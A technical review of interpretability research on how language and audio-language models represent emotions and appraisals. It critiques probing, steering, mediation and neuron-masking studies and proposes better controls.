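The near-zero similarity in the last layer is also ambiguous, because probes with dissimilar weights can still give similar readings. For example, a hidden state might have one coordinate that distinguishes good events from bad ones, with a typical spread of 10, and two unrelated coordinates with a spread of 0.1. If the pleasantness probe has weights (0.1, 1, 0) and the joy probe has weights (0.1, 0, 1), the cosine similarity of the weights is only 0.01, but the readings have a correlation of 0.99 because both depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

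Near-zero similarity can therefore explain why adding the appraisal vector doesn't change the label, but it doesn't show that the model has separated appraisals from emotions. A better test of separation would be to correlate the two probes' readings on unseen texts. Researchers could also steer the late layers with the average difference between the hidden states of pleasant and unpleasant texts. In the example, that difference lies along the first coordinate, so adding it would change both readings, whereas adding the pleasantness probe's weights would hardly affect the joy reading.

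## Whether appraisals cause the emotion judgment

When Tak and colleagues raised other-agency at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the model answered "anger" more often. We would expect this if the model infers who is to blame and derives the emotion from that. But steering could have the same effect in a model that doesn't derive the emotion from blame, and the researchers concede that they can't distinguish these cases with their data.

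### Three structures behind the same result

Suppose a neighbour leaves a gate open and the writer's dog gets out. A model could arrive at "anger" in at least three ways:

- **Appraisal first:** it represents the neighbour as responsible and derives anger from that.
- **Emotion first:** it goes straight from the text to anger, then infers from the anger that somebody else is responsible.
- **In parallel:** it derives the anger and the neighbour's responsibility separately from the text.

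If the appraisal comes first, raising other-agency changes an input to the emotion judgment. In the other two structures, the emotion doesn't depend on the appraisal, so changing the appraisal alone should not affect the emotion.

Steering can still work in those structures, because the added direction may not represent other-agency alone. Writers in crowd-enVENT who reported anger typically rated other-agency high, so a probe can partly predict the rating by detecting anger. The probe's direction then overlaps with the direction that later layers read as anger. If the cosine similarity between the two is 0.3, a step of 4 along the probe's direction also moves the hidden state 1.2 towards anger.

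Tak and colleagues removed what each appraisal vector shares with the other appraisal vectors, but not what it shares with the emotion vectors. Removing that overlap too would be a simple check. If steering still produced "anger", the overlap would be a less likely explanation for the effect, although later layers might use a direction for anger that the emotion probe missed.

### Holding blame fixed

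An appraisal mediates between a situation and an emotion if the situation affects the emotion through the appraisal. To establish this, researchers must show that changing the situation changes the appraisal, and that holding the appraisal at its old value blocks the change in emotion. Steering tests neither, because it changes the appraisal while the situation stays the same.

A suitable pair of texts would differ only in who is to blame:

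- "I left the gate open and the dog got out."
- "My neighbour left the gate open and the dog got out."

The model should favour "guilt" for the first and "anger" for the second. Let D be the logit of "anger" minus the logit of "guilt", and let ẑ be a direction of length 1 for other people's responsibility. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Run both sentences and record D for each.
2. Check that the reading along ẑ is higher for the neighbour sentence.
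3. Run the neighbour sentence again, but from an early layer onwards replace its reading along ẑ with the one from the "I" sentence, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged.
4. Calculate how much of the change in D this blocks:

share blocked = 1 − (D_held − D_I) / (D_neighbour − D_I)

Suppose D is −2 for the "I" sentence and 3 for the neighbour sentence. If holding blame fixed lowers D from 3 to −1, it blocks 80 per cent of the change, and the model answers "guilt" although the text blames the neighbour. If D falls only to 2.8, holding blame fixed blocks 4 per cent, and most of the effect must come through something other than blame.

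Holding the emotion fixed instead would separate the two remaining structures:

| Change to the neighbour run | Appraisal first | Emotion first | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold blame at its "I" level | "Anger" loses its lead | "Anger" keeps its lead | "Anger" keeps its lead |
| Hold the emotion at its "I" level | Blame still moves to the neighbour | Blame no longer moves | Blame still moves to the neighbour |

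These predictions assume that the blame and emotion directions don't overlap. If ẑ contains some anger, holding it fixed also suppresses anger directly, and the experiment has the same problem as steering. One remedy is to derive ẑ from pairs with little emotion, such as "I painted the fence" and "My neighbour painted the fence". But that direction might only track who acted. A sentence like "My neighbour left the gate open because I told him to" would test this, since the neighbour still acts but the writer shares the blame.

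Emotion labels stop getting easier to read at around layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, so an intervention that starts later may not change an emotion the model has already computed. The researchers would also have to hold blame fixed in every layer after the first, because attention can bring information about the neighbour back to the final colon. They would have to hold it fixed at the words both sentences share, from "left" onwards, as well.

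A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. If the model still favored "anger", it might not use blame, or it might hold a second copy of the information in a direction the researchers didn't change. Training a new blame probe on the altered runs would help tell these apart, because the probe should fail if the intervention removed the difference.

### A test with jealousy

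*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* reports an experiment close to this one. It is about jealousy of someone who does better. Psychologists link this jealousy to the judgments that the other person is superior and that the activity matters to one's sense of self. For each judgment, the researchers derived a direction from up to 200 pairs of short texts. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either amazes the audience or forgets the words.

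They tested the directions on new texts in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding either direction in the middle to late layers raised the models' jealousy ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. A direction for the day of the week (Tuesday or Thursday) had little effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the shift in ratings.

In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers also removed the directions at layer 23:

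x ← x − (ẑᵀx)ẑ

This intervention lowered the jealousy ratings, which is evidence that the model uses something along those directions. But it sets the reading to zero regardless of what the other person achieved, and zero does not necessarily mean that nobody is superior. The directions may also partly represent jealousy itself, because the researchers removed only what the two judgments and the weekday shared with one another.

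Their texts would suit a proper mediation test. In one scenario, a baseball player stays on the bench while a teammate either becomes the starting pitcher or also misses the cut. Researchers could give the model the version where the teammate succeeds, while holding superiority at its level from the other version. If superiority mediates the effect, jealousy should fall about as much as it does when the text is switched to the other version.

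### Neurons tied to attributes of emotions

Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, looked for appraisals and other attributes in groups of neurons. They used RoBERTa, an older language model that learned by filling in missing words. They took Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels and made a yes-or-no task for each emotion, such as deciding whether a comment expresses remorse. For each task they trained a prompt of 100 vectors to replace a written question, and left the model's weights unchanged. Average accuracy ranged from 68.0 per cent for realisation to 96.4 per cent for gratitude.

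People rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes. Two were pleasantness and arousal, six covered resemblance to typical facial expressions, and six were appraisals: control, fairness, expectedness, familiarity, how much the event related to oneself, and how much it related to others.

To link neurons to these attributes, the researchers gave RoBERTa each task's prompt without a comment and recorded the activations of its 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They calculated how much each neuron's activation differed between the two emotions in each of the 351 possible pairs. They did the same with people's ratings of each attribute, then compared how the pairs ranked by each kind of difference. A neuron ranked high for fairness if it responded differently to emotions that people rate differently on fairness and similarly to emotions that they rate alike. Every attribute had related neurons, spread over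 all the layers.

The researchers then set the top 1,500 to 6,000 neurons for one attribute at a time to zero while the model classified comments. They measured how much more accuracy fell than when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. The difference was greatest at 4,000 neurons, or 11 per cent of the total. For 12 of the 14 attributes, the effect was significant for at least some numbers of neurons. The exceptions were relation to oneself and resemblance to a disgusted face.

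In a separate experiment, 61 people judged how similar the 27 emotions were to one another. An attribute counted as important if people judged emotions that differed on it to be dissimilar. At 4,000 neurons, an attribute's importance and the damage from zeroing its neurons had an average correlation of 0.473.

This correlation is evidence that the model uses the attributes, because the importance scores come from people who never saw the model. If zeroing the neurons only disrupted RoBERTa generally, we would not expect more damage for attributes that matter more to people.

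The correlation is less certain than its reported p-value (below 10⁻¹⁵) suggests. Li and colleagues calculated it for each of the 27 tasks and treated the results as independent, but every task used the same neuron groups and importance scores. With only 14 attributes, a single correlation of 0.473 would have a p-value of about 0.09.

The experiment also doesn't show what the neurons contribute. The researchers chose them by their response to prompts that describe no event, so the neurons may represent which emotion the model should look for. If so, zeroing the fairness neurons could make RoBERTa worse at understanding the question without affecting any judgment about whether the event in a comment was unfair.

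Attributes that are important to people by definition distinguish emotions well, and neurons that match them probably do too. Removing those neurons would therefore do more damage even if the model never appraised anything. A closer control would zero neurons that distinguish the 27 emotions equally well but don't match the attribute.

The pattern of damage could help distinguish these explanations. If the fairness neurons carried a judgment about fairness, zeroing them should impair anger more than amusement. The researchers tested whether the 27 tasks fell into distinct groups by how much the zeroing impaired them, and found no evidence that they did. But that test could miss a gradual difference between emotions.

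### Changing appraisals in the text

Researchers can also change an appraisal in the prompt and check whether the predicted emotion changes accordingly. *CAREBench* does this with 1,000 people's accounts of recent events. Each narrator also explained in words how much the event mattered, whether they had expected it, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control and who was responsible. For 500 of the accounts, five other people answered the same questions on the narrator's behalf.

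The researchers selected cases in which a narrator's and an observer's ratings fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They kept the story but replaced the narrator's explanation with the observer's. The resulting shifts in predicted emotional intensity most closely matched the differences between the two people's ratings when the explanation concerned goal congruence, meaning whether the event helped or hurt the narrator.

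Most of the six models therefore respond to appraisals that someone states for them, which is weaker evidence that they make those appraisals on their own. The explanations can also reveal the emotion. One observer wrote that a cancelled flight to Disneyland Paris was a "massive disappointment" for the children. An explanation of how an event helped or hurt comes close to stating its valence, which may be why goal congruence had the strongest effect.

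Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and the counselling model PsyLLM, labelled negative emotions reasonably well but responded less to the replaced explanations. So a model can choose the right label without being very sensitive to appraisals.

The models were least accurate at judging responsibility, control and certainty, which people also found hard to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised error of 0.32 when judging whether the narrator was responsible, compared with 0.39 for the human observers. Its error was 0.39 when judging whether somebody else was responsible, compared with 0.40 for the observers.

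Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, varied blame in a simpler setting, using 432 stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The stories vary in the outcome, whether the main character finds it fair and whom that character holds accountable. Four models, OpenAI's o3-mini and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had to choose one of six emotions for each story. They chose the one that appraisal theory predicts in 52.0 to 57.9 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

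The models' ratings of emotional intensity depended mostly on the outcome and on fairness, while accountability made little difference. Gemma 7B, for example, gave high anger ratings whenever the story called the outcome unfair, even if neither person had betrayed the other.

In another 150 prompts, Yeo and Jaidka named the character's emotion and asked the models to infer the outcome and the appraisals. All four models linked emotions to goal conduciveness, which is close to goal congruence. For example, o3-mini's rating was 2.0 points higher for joy than for anger. Llama 3.1 8B's accountability ratings, however, did not differ significantly between emotions, and the other three models did not reliably match emotions to the expected kind of blame.

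Blame may be unusually ambiguous in these stories, because somebody who trusts a partner and is betrayed can blame the partner or their own decision to trust. Llama 3.1 8B may also have an internal representation of blame that affects the emotion label but fail to turn it into a questionnaire rating, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation.

### What answers can reveal about internal steps

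A model's answers can count against some explanations. If its predicted emotion never changes when the text blames somebody else, the prediction doesn't depend on who is to blame. But if the model answers "anger" for the emotion and "the neighbour" for who is to blame, all three structures remain possible.

Asking a model to write down its appraisals before naming the emotion doesn't solve this. When *CAREBench* added GPT-5.2's own written appraisals to the prompt, the model's F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.10. The models' written appraisals tended to exaggerate the emotion, so they may be a poor record of what produced the original answers.

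A prompt that names the emotion can lead a model to derive appraisals from it. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how eight models and 72 people rate 270 situations on 17 appraisals. The models' ratings differ more sharply between emotions than people's do, and vary less within each emotion. But every prompt also names the emotion the person felt, so a model could derive high self-responsibility from the word "guilt" without considering who caused the event. This shortcut would produce the same sharp differences. The researchers treat the ratings only as descriptions of behaviour, not as evidence about the models' activations.

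## How emotion-selective neurons are found and tested

The search for neurons devoted to one feeling began with a recurrent network rather than a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. It read text one character at a time and carried forward a single state of 4,096 numbers, or units. Because it had no attention mechanism for looking back at earlier text, that state had to contain anything about a review that would matter later.

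One of the 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on its value sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used every unit. The network wrote mostly favourable reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at 1, and mostly unfavourable ones when they fixed it at −1. The unit responded to more than single words. In an example from OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a reviewer complains that 99.8 per cent of something "got lost in the film". The unit's value fell at "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence.

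Other units carry much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on short film reviews went from 91.76 to 91.87 per cent. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment unit alone, which scored 88.52 per cent. But they removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, so the experiment can't show what text the network would generate without it.

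### What selectivity requires

In the weak sense, a neuron is selective for an emotion if it responds more to texts with that emotion than to other texts. The strict sense adds a test by removal. Let D(e, f) be the fall in accuracy on texts about emotion f when researchers switch off the neurons they chose for emotion e. A set of disgust neurons passes if, for every other emotion f,

D(disgust, disgust) > D(disgust, f) and D(disgust, disgust) > D(random, disgust)

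Here "random" means the same number of neurons, drawn at random. The first condition rules out general damage. The second matters because switching off almost any neurons may change some labels, for example if a model scores "disgust" only slightly above "anger" on most disgusting stories. The random neurons should come from the same layers and be active about as often, since switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing. Li and colleagues compared the attribute neurons in RoBERTa with random neurons.

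*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared the effect of switching off neurons chosen for one language with the effect of switching off random neurons, and also measured the effect on other languages. GPT-4 rated the Chinese answers of LLaMA-2 70B at 4.30 out of 10. The rating fell to 2.46 when the researchers switched off the neurons chosen for Chinese, but only to 4.18 when they switched off random neurons. Switching off the Chinese neurons hardly changed the rating of Vietnamese answers (3.70 to 3.64). But switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the rating of Spanish answers by 1.50 points and French answers by 1.62, so their effect was not specific to Spanish. Neurons chosen for similar emotions, such as anger and disgust, could have the same problem.

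### Choosing neurons by entropy

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, adapted this method to emotions in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They used GPT-4o to expand 315 topics to 5,040. For each topic, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten short dialogues for each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), with instructions to convey the emotion vividly. Three models then labelled each dialogue, and the researchers kept those that at least two of the models labelled with the intended emotion.

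This left 293,715 of the 302,400 dialogues, but the counts by emotion don't quite fit the description. Gemini wrote 50,400 for each emotion, yet the final set has 55,054 for happiness and 38,709 for surprise. Filtering alone can't add dialogues to a category, so some must have changed labels.

The researchers used 95 per cent of the dialogues to choose neurons and the rest for testing. For each feed-forward neuron u, they calculated the share P(u, e) of tokens in dialogues about emotion e on which its activation was above zero. They divided the six shares by their sum to get p(u, e), then calculated the entropy:

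H(u) = −Σₑ p(u, e) ln p(u, e)

Entropy is 0 if the neuron is active for only one emotion and ln 6, or 1.79, if it is equally active for all six. Lee and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. Four invented neurons show what this rule rewards:

| Neuron | Active on anger | Active on disgust | Active on each other emotion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally active for all | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.79 |
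| Prefers anger | 30% | 6% | 6% | 1.50 |
| Shared by anger and disgust | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Almost always silent | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The almost silent neuron ranks first, although switching it off would change almost nothing. Tang, Luo and colleagues excluded such neurons by requiring a minimum activation probability, but Lee and colleagues don't mention a minimum. The shared neuron ranks above the one that prefers anger, although the shared neuron's activation doesn't distinguish anger from disgust. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the original rule likewise classifies neurons shared by several languages as language-specific.

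The ranking also depends on which categories researchers compare, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes for languages. A neuron active for happiness and pride would look specific to happiness in a study without pride. The rule also counts only how often a neuron is active, so it misses a neuron that is active on every token but ten times as strongly for fear.

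### Where the neurons are

In the 8B model, Lee and colleagues found 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,629 for fear, 1,598 for disgust, 1,570 for sadness, 1,320 for happiness and 1,070 for surprise. These counts total 9,069, but the selected neurons are 1 per cent of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, or about 4,600, so each counts towards about two emotions on average. The anger and disgust neurons overlap by about 48 per cent in this model and 43 per cent in the 70B model. Happiness neurons overlap with those for anger and disgust by only 4 to 8 per cent in the 8B model. In the 70B model, sadness has the most neurons (8,314) and surprise again has the fewest (4,976).

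The 8B model has few of these neurons in its early layers, many in the middle and fewer towards the end, with a small rise near the last layer. In the 70B model they are common from the first layers through the middle and become rarer in the upper layers.

This distribution may reflect the dialogues as much as the model. Maheswaran and Desarkar applied the entropy rule to several emotion datasets and found roughly 100 to 300 neurons per layer in each. Only about 10 to 20 per layer were common to the datasets, and fewer than 10 when the prompt contained no instruction. This overlap is still larger than expected by chance, since two random sets of 200 neurons in a layer of 14,336 would share about three. But most neurons the rule selects on one dataset don't qualify on another. The emotion linked to a neuron could also change with the prompt, even for the same texts.

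### What happened when the neurons were masked

Lee and colleagues then masked the neurons for one emotion at a time and had the models label the test dialogues:

| Model | Emotion masked and tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | Disgust | 96.11% → 37.22% |
| 8B | Happiness | Almost none |
| 8B | Anger | Slight rise |
| 70B | Surprise | 93.17% → 73.83% |
| 70B | Disgust | Almost none |

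Disgust thus has the most important neurons in the smaller model and apparently dispensable ones in the larger.

In the 70B model, the researchers also masked neurons in one part of the network at a time. Accuracy on surprise fell by 4.15 per cent when they masked the surprise neurons in the bottom layers, by 10.46 per cent for the middle layers and by 20.75 per cent for all layers. These appear to be relative changes, because masking all layers took accuracy from 93.17 to 73.83, a fall of 19.34 points, or 20.76 per cent of the starting value. Masking fear neurons in all layers lowered accuracy on fear by 2.44 per cent. Masking disgust neurons in the top layers lowered accuracy on disgust by 1.63 per cent, but masking those in the bottom layers could raise it.

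They also increased the share of masked neurons from 1 to 5 per cent. The loss for anger grew from about 2 per cent to between 4 and 5, while the loss for surprise barely grew, from just over 20 per cent to 21 or 22. The paper describes the masking percentages as shares of an emotion's own neurons. But masking 1 per cent for surprise had about the same effect as masking the full set, so the percentages are more likely shares of all the neurons in the model. If so, the first 1 per cent selected by the rule included most of the neurons that matter for surprise.

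Lee and colleagues report no comparison with masking random neurons. The collapse of disgust in the 8B model is too large to dismiss, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of it depends on which neurons were masked. Masking any few thousand neurons could produce the smaller losses, such as 2.44 per cent for fear.

### Why accuracy can hold up or rise

Lee and colleagues suggest that masking sometimes has no effect because other neurons take over. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed an attention layer and similarly saw another layer compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation when single attention heads were removed, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

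Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on for this to happen. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the right answer. The researchers weakened that signal by degrees and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ

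The signal is normal at λ = 1, absent at λ = 0 and reversed at λ = −1. Of 81 directions, 68 responded reliably, and γ was negative in 52 of those. For example, if "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the direction contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, which works against the right answer, and +1 when the signal is absent. The direction follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like a backup switching on.

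Neurons of this kind could also explain why masking sometimes raises accuracy. The entropy rule selects neurons by when they are active, not by which way they push the answer. A neuron that is active mainly on angry dialogues may lower the score of "anger", so masking it would help the model. Neurons chosen for their effect could behave differently. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranks neurons by how far they push towards an emotion direction, and zeroing the top two to four per layer caused most of the drop in emotion score.

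Neurons that serve several purposes also complicate the results. Maheswaran and Desarkar found a larger number of common neurons when the prompt included an instruction, and they suspect that some of them respond to the instruction. Masking such neurons could make a model worse at the task without affecting how it represents any emotion.

Masking could also change the model's default answer. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found feed-forward neurons in Llama-2 7B that favour a particular label regardless of the text. Removing such neurons, along with biased attention heads, improved results across 12 datasets.

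The results for the 8B model would fit well with a change in its default answer. When Lee and colleagues masked its disgust neurons, most of the errors were "anger". Masking the anger neurons, many of which are also disgust neurons, slightly raised accuracy on anger. Both results would follow if masking made the model answer "anger" too often. Accuracy on one emotion can't reveal this, because it doesn't measure how often the model gives that label to other texts.

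Further experiments could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Other neurons take over | Mask the suspected backups as well | Accuracy falls only when both groups are off |
| Some neurons oppose the label | Mask neurons that raise the label's score and those that lower it separately | Accuracy falls in one case and rises in the other |
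| Neurons serve several purposes | Ask about something else in the same dialogues | Those answers get worse too |
| The rule picks the wrong neurons | Choose neurons by their effect on one set of texts and mask them on another | The same number of neurons does more damage |
| The default answer has changed | After masking, add one constant to each label's score | Most of the lost accuracy returns |

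The last experiment is the cheapest, since it only needs the label scores from runs the researchers have already done.

### Masking until accuracy falls

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, found that ordinary masking often improves accuracy. They studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with five datasets, but only DailyDialogue is about emotion. The others cover metaphor (TroFi), hyperbole (HYPO), humour (ColBERT) and sarcasm (IAC-v2).

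They too selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, then either set them to zero or gave them the average activation of the other neurons in their layer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to replace a component's activation with its own average over a dataset. Using the average of the other neurons could make a normally almost inactive neuron much more active.

Their alternative, adaptive masking, has four steps:

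1. Record each neuron's average activation on texts with the target label and on other texts. Divide the absolute difference between the two averages by the neuron's overall average.
2. Keep the top 10 per cent of neurons by this measure, subject to a threshold τ.
3. Weaken these neurons instead of switching them off, with n′ = n(1 − αA/Aᵐᵃˣ). The paper doesn't define the ratio A/Aᵐᵃˣ precisely, but if it is 0.5 and α is 0.8, the neuron keeps 60 per cent of its activation.
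4. Measure accuracy on a development set. If it hasn't fallen, raise τ and α and try again.

The changes in accuracy on DailyDialogue, and on a second emotion dataset, IEMOCAP, were:

| Emotion | Zero | Average | Adaptive | Adaptive, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 | −7.31 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 | −6.83 |
| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 | −10.25 |
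| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 | −6.37 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 | −12.39 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 | −11.65 |

The fourth step of adaptive masking strengthens the masking whenever accuracy holds up, so the procedure is designed to lower accuracy on the development set. The consistent falls are therefore weaker evidence than Zheng and colleagues suggest that adaptive masking is a more reliable test. The falls on new texts show that the damage carries over, but it probably would with many other sets of neurons too. To show that these neurons are special, the researchers would have to run the same loop on random ones. They report neither that test nor the effects on other emotions, so they have not met either condition for strict selectivity.

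The methods also differ in which neurons they mask and perhaps in how many. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 10 per cent refers to all neurons or only to those with low entropy. If it means all neurons, adaptive masking affects ten times as many as zeroing does, so the larger falls are weak evidence for the benefits of weakening neurons gradually.

Zheng and colleagues' zeroing results are hard to reconcile with those of Lee and colleagues, who used the same model and nominally the same rule. Masking disgust neurons lowered accuracy by 59 points in Lee's study but raised it by 3.47 points in Zheng's. The layers don't match either. Zheng and colleagues found few emotion neurons in the first 25 of 32 layers and most near the top.

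The different texts may be responsible, or the formula may be. Zheng and colleagues print the entropy without dividing the six shares by their sum. With that formula, a neuron active on 99 per cent of tokens for every emotion scores 0.06, while the neuron in the earlier example that prefers anger scores 1.21. The rule would then favour neurons that are nearly always active or nearly always silent, whatever the emotion. Some of the always-active ones might push the model towards a default label, so zeroing them could well raise accuracy. This may only be a misprint, and the code would show whether it is.

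Zheng and colleagues also report that adding a neuron's average activation on texts with a target emotion made the model choose that emotion more often. Adding average activations from rhetorical texts improved recognition of most emotions, with metaphor helping fear most, but humour made happiness and surprise harder to recognise. A comparison with averages from plain, literal texts would show whether the rhetoric matters or whether any extra activation of the emotion neurons helps.

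### Emotion neurons across languages

In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) looked for emotion neurons in XLM-R, a multilingual model they had fine-tuned to label English texts as joy, love, anger, fear, sadness or neutral. They tested it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the summary token's hidden state in layer 11, the second-to-last layer, rather than units inside a feed-forward sublayer.

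The researchers standardised each coordinate's activations within each language, averaged them for each label and calculated how much the averages varied between labels. They treated coordinates with high variance as possible emotion neurons. The plot for sadness had a few sharp peaks, while the plot for joy was spread over many coordinates. It is unclear what these plots measure, because variance between labels gives one value per coordinate, not one for each emotion.

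The researchers called a neuron "polyglot" if its activation for an emotion exceeded 0.5 in all four languages. About 15 per cent of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot, and 35 per cent were active in only one language. Slovenian had 13 of these single-language neurons, Japanese had 98 and Arabic had 111.

The study leaves ablation for future work, so it doesn't show that the model uses any of these neurons. The model's F1 scores were also low, at 0.35 to 0.44. And because the model was trained to separate these six labels at the summary token, the neurons that distinguish them there may be a product of that training. If so, they would be weak evidence that a language model develops emotion neurons on its own.

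### What "emotion neuron" can mean

In text models, "emotion-selective" is justified as a statistical description of a neuron that is active more often, or more strongly, on texts with one emotion than on texts with others. The description should specify the model, the texts and the prompt, because it can stop being true when any of these changes.

There is little evidence so far for emotion-selective neurons in the stronger sense, meaning neurons that a model needs for one emotion in particular. The best candidates are sets of neurons, such as the 1,598 disgust neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the evidence doesn't show which neurons in a set matter or whether they all do the same job. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) report in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* that switching off one emotion's neurons in models that process speech mainly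 harms recognition of that emotion. Strict selectivity requires this pattern, which may also exist in text models.

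## Emotion neurons in models that process speech and images

Speech conveys emotion through the voice as well as the words. Zhao and colleagues searched for emotion neurons in three models that take recordings as input and answer in text: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They used clips from three collections, IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast. For each clip, the model chose among anger, joy, sadness, neutral and either frustration (IEMOCAP) or surprise (MELD and MSP-Podcast).

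The researchers numbered the emotion options in a new random order for every clip and asked the model for only the number. "Anger" might be option 2 for one clip and option 5 for the next, so a neuron that only prepares the answer token can't be selective for anger. Most of the text experiments couldn't rule out such neurons, because the answer was the emotion word itself. But the emotion words still appear among the options, so a neuron could contribute by matching the clip to the word "anger".

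### Four rules for choosing neurons

Each feed-forward neuron in these models has a gate, a number that scales the neuron's output. Using only clips that the model labelled correctly, Zhao and colleagues calculated the same activation share P(u, e) as Lee and colleagues, counting neuron u as active on a token if its gate was above zero. They then ranked the neurons in four ways and kept the top 0.5 per cent for each emotion:

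| Rule | Score of neuron u for emotion e |
|---|---|
| Frequency | P(u, e) |
| Entropy (lowest first) | −Σ p(u, f) ln p(u, f), as in the study by Lee and colleagues |
| Mean deviation | The absolute difference between P(u, e) and the average of P(u, f) over all emotions |
| Contrast | P(u, e) minus the second-highest P(u, f) if e is the neuron's top emotion, otherwise 0 |

Four invented neurons show how much the choice matters. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of tokens on which each neuron is active, and the rest give its scores for anger:

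| Neuron | Anger | Frustration | Each other emotion | Frequency | Entropy | Mean deviation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 88 | 90 | 1.61 | 1.6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 1.56 | 16 | 20 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 1.33 | 24 | 0 |

Each rule picks a different neuron. Frequency picks A, which is active on nearly everything, and entropy picks B, which is almost always silent. Mean deviation picks D, although D doesn't distinguish anger from frustration. Contrast picks C, and it assigns each neuron to a single emotion, so its lists don't overlap, unlike the entropy lists of Lee and colleagues.

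### Switching the neurons off and amplifying them

Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons for one emotion at a time by setting their gates to zero. In a separate experiment, they amplified them by multiplying the gates by a number above 1. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the three collections, in percentage points, first for the target emotion and then for the others:

| | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
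|---|---|---|---|
| Off, frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Off, entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Off, mean deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Off, contrast | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |
| Off, random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Amplified, contrast | +2.7 / −0.6 | +1.9 / −0.8 | +3.4 / −0.7 |

The −0.8 for Kimi-Audio corrects an apparent sign error. The paper prints −0.4, which doesn't fit the gap it reports between the target and the other emotions. Without intervention, the three models averaged 46, 57 and 54 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

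On average, the lists chosen by mean deviation and contrast meet both conditions for strict selectivity. The random neurons are a weak control because they may be active less often than the selected ones. The results for the other emotions are a better control because they show that intervening on neurons chosen by the same rule for one emotion, such as sadness, does little harm to the recognition of another, such as anger.

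Still, the neurons may affect which emotion the model tends to choose more than how well it recognises emotions. Each test set has equal numbers of clips per emotion, so the change in overall accuracy is (target + 4 × others)/5. Amplification changes overall accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points in the three models. Amplifying the anger neurons seems to make a model answer "anger" more often, with about as many new errors as new correct answers. Switching off the contrast neurons lowers overall accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.4 points, so part of the large loss on the target emotion may also come from the model choosing it less often.

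Amplifying the neurons for all five emotions at once didn't reliably improve accuracy either. At the highest strength, it raised the average by 1.0 point in Audio Flamingo 3 and lowered it by 3.2 points in Kimi-Audio.

### Layers and data

On MSP-Podcast, Zhao and colleagues found the selected neurons mainly in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22 of 28, with few in layers 15 to 18. This pattern varies between studies. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the contrast rule to the same collection and also tested Qwen2.5-Omni, but found few neurons in the early layers and a concentration in the middle. It included fear instead of surprise among the emotions. It also left the instruction's tokens out of the count, which the earlier paper doesn't mention doing.

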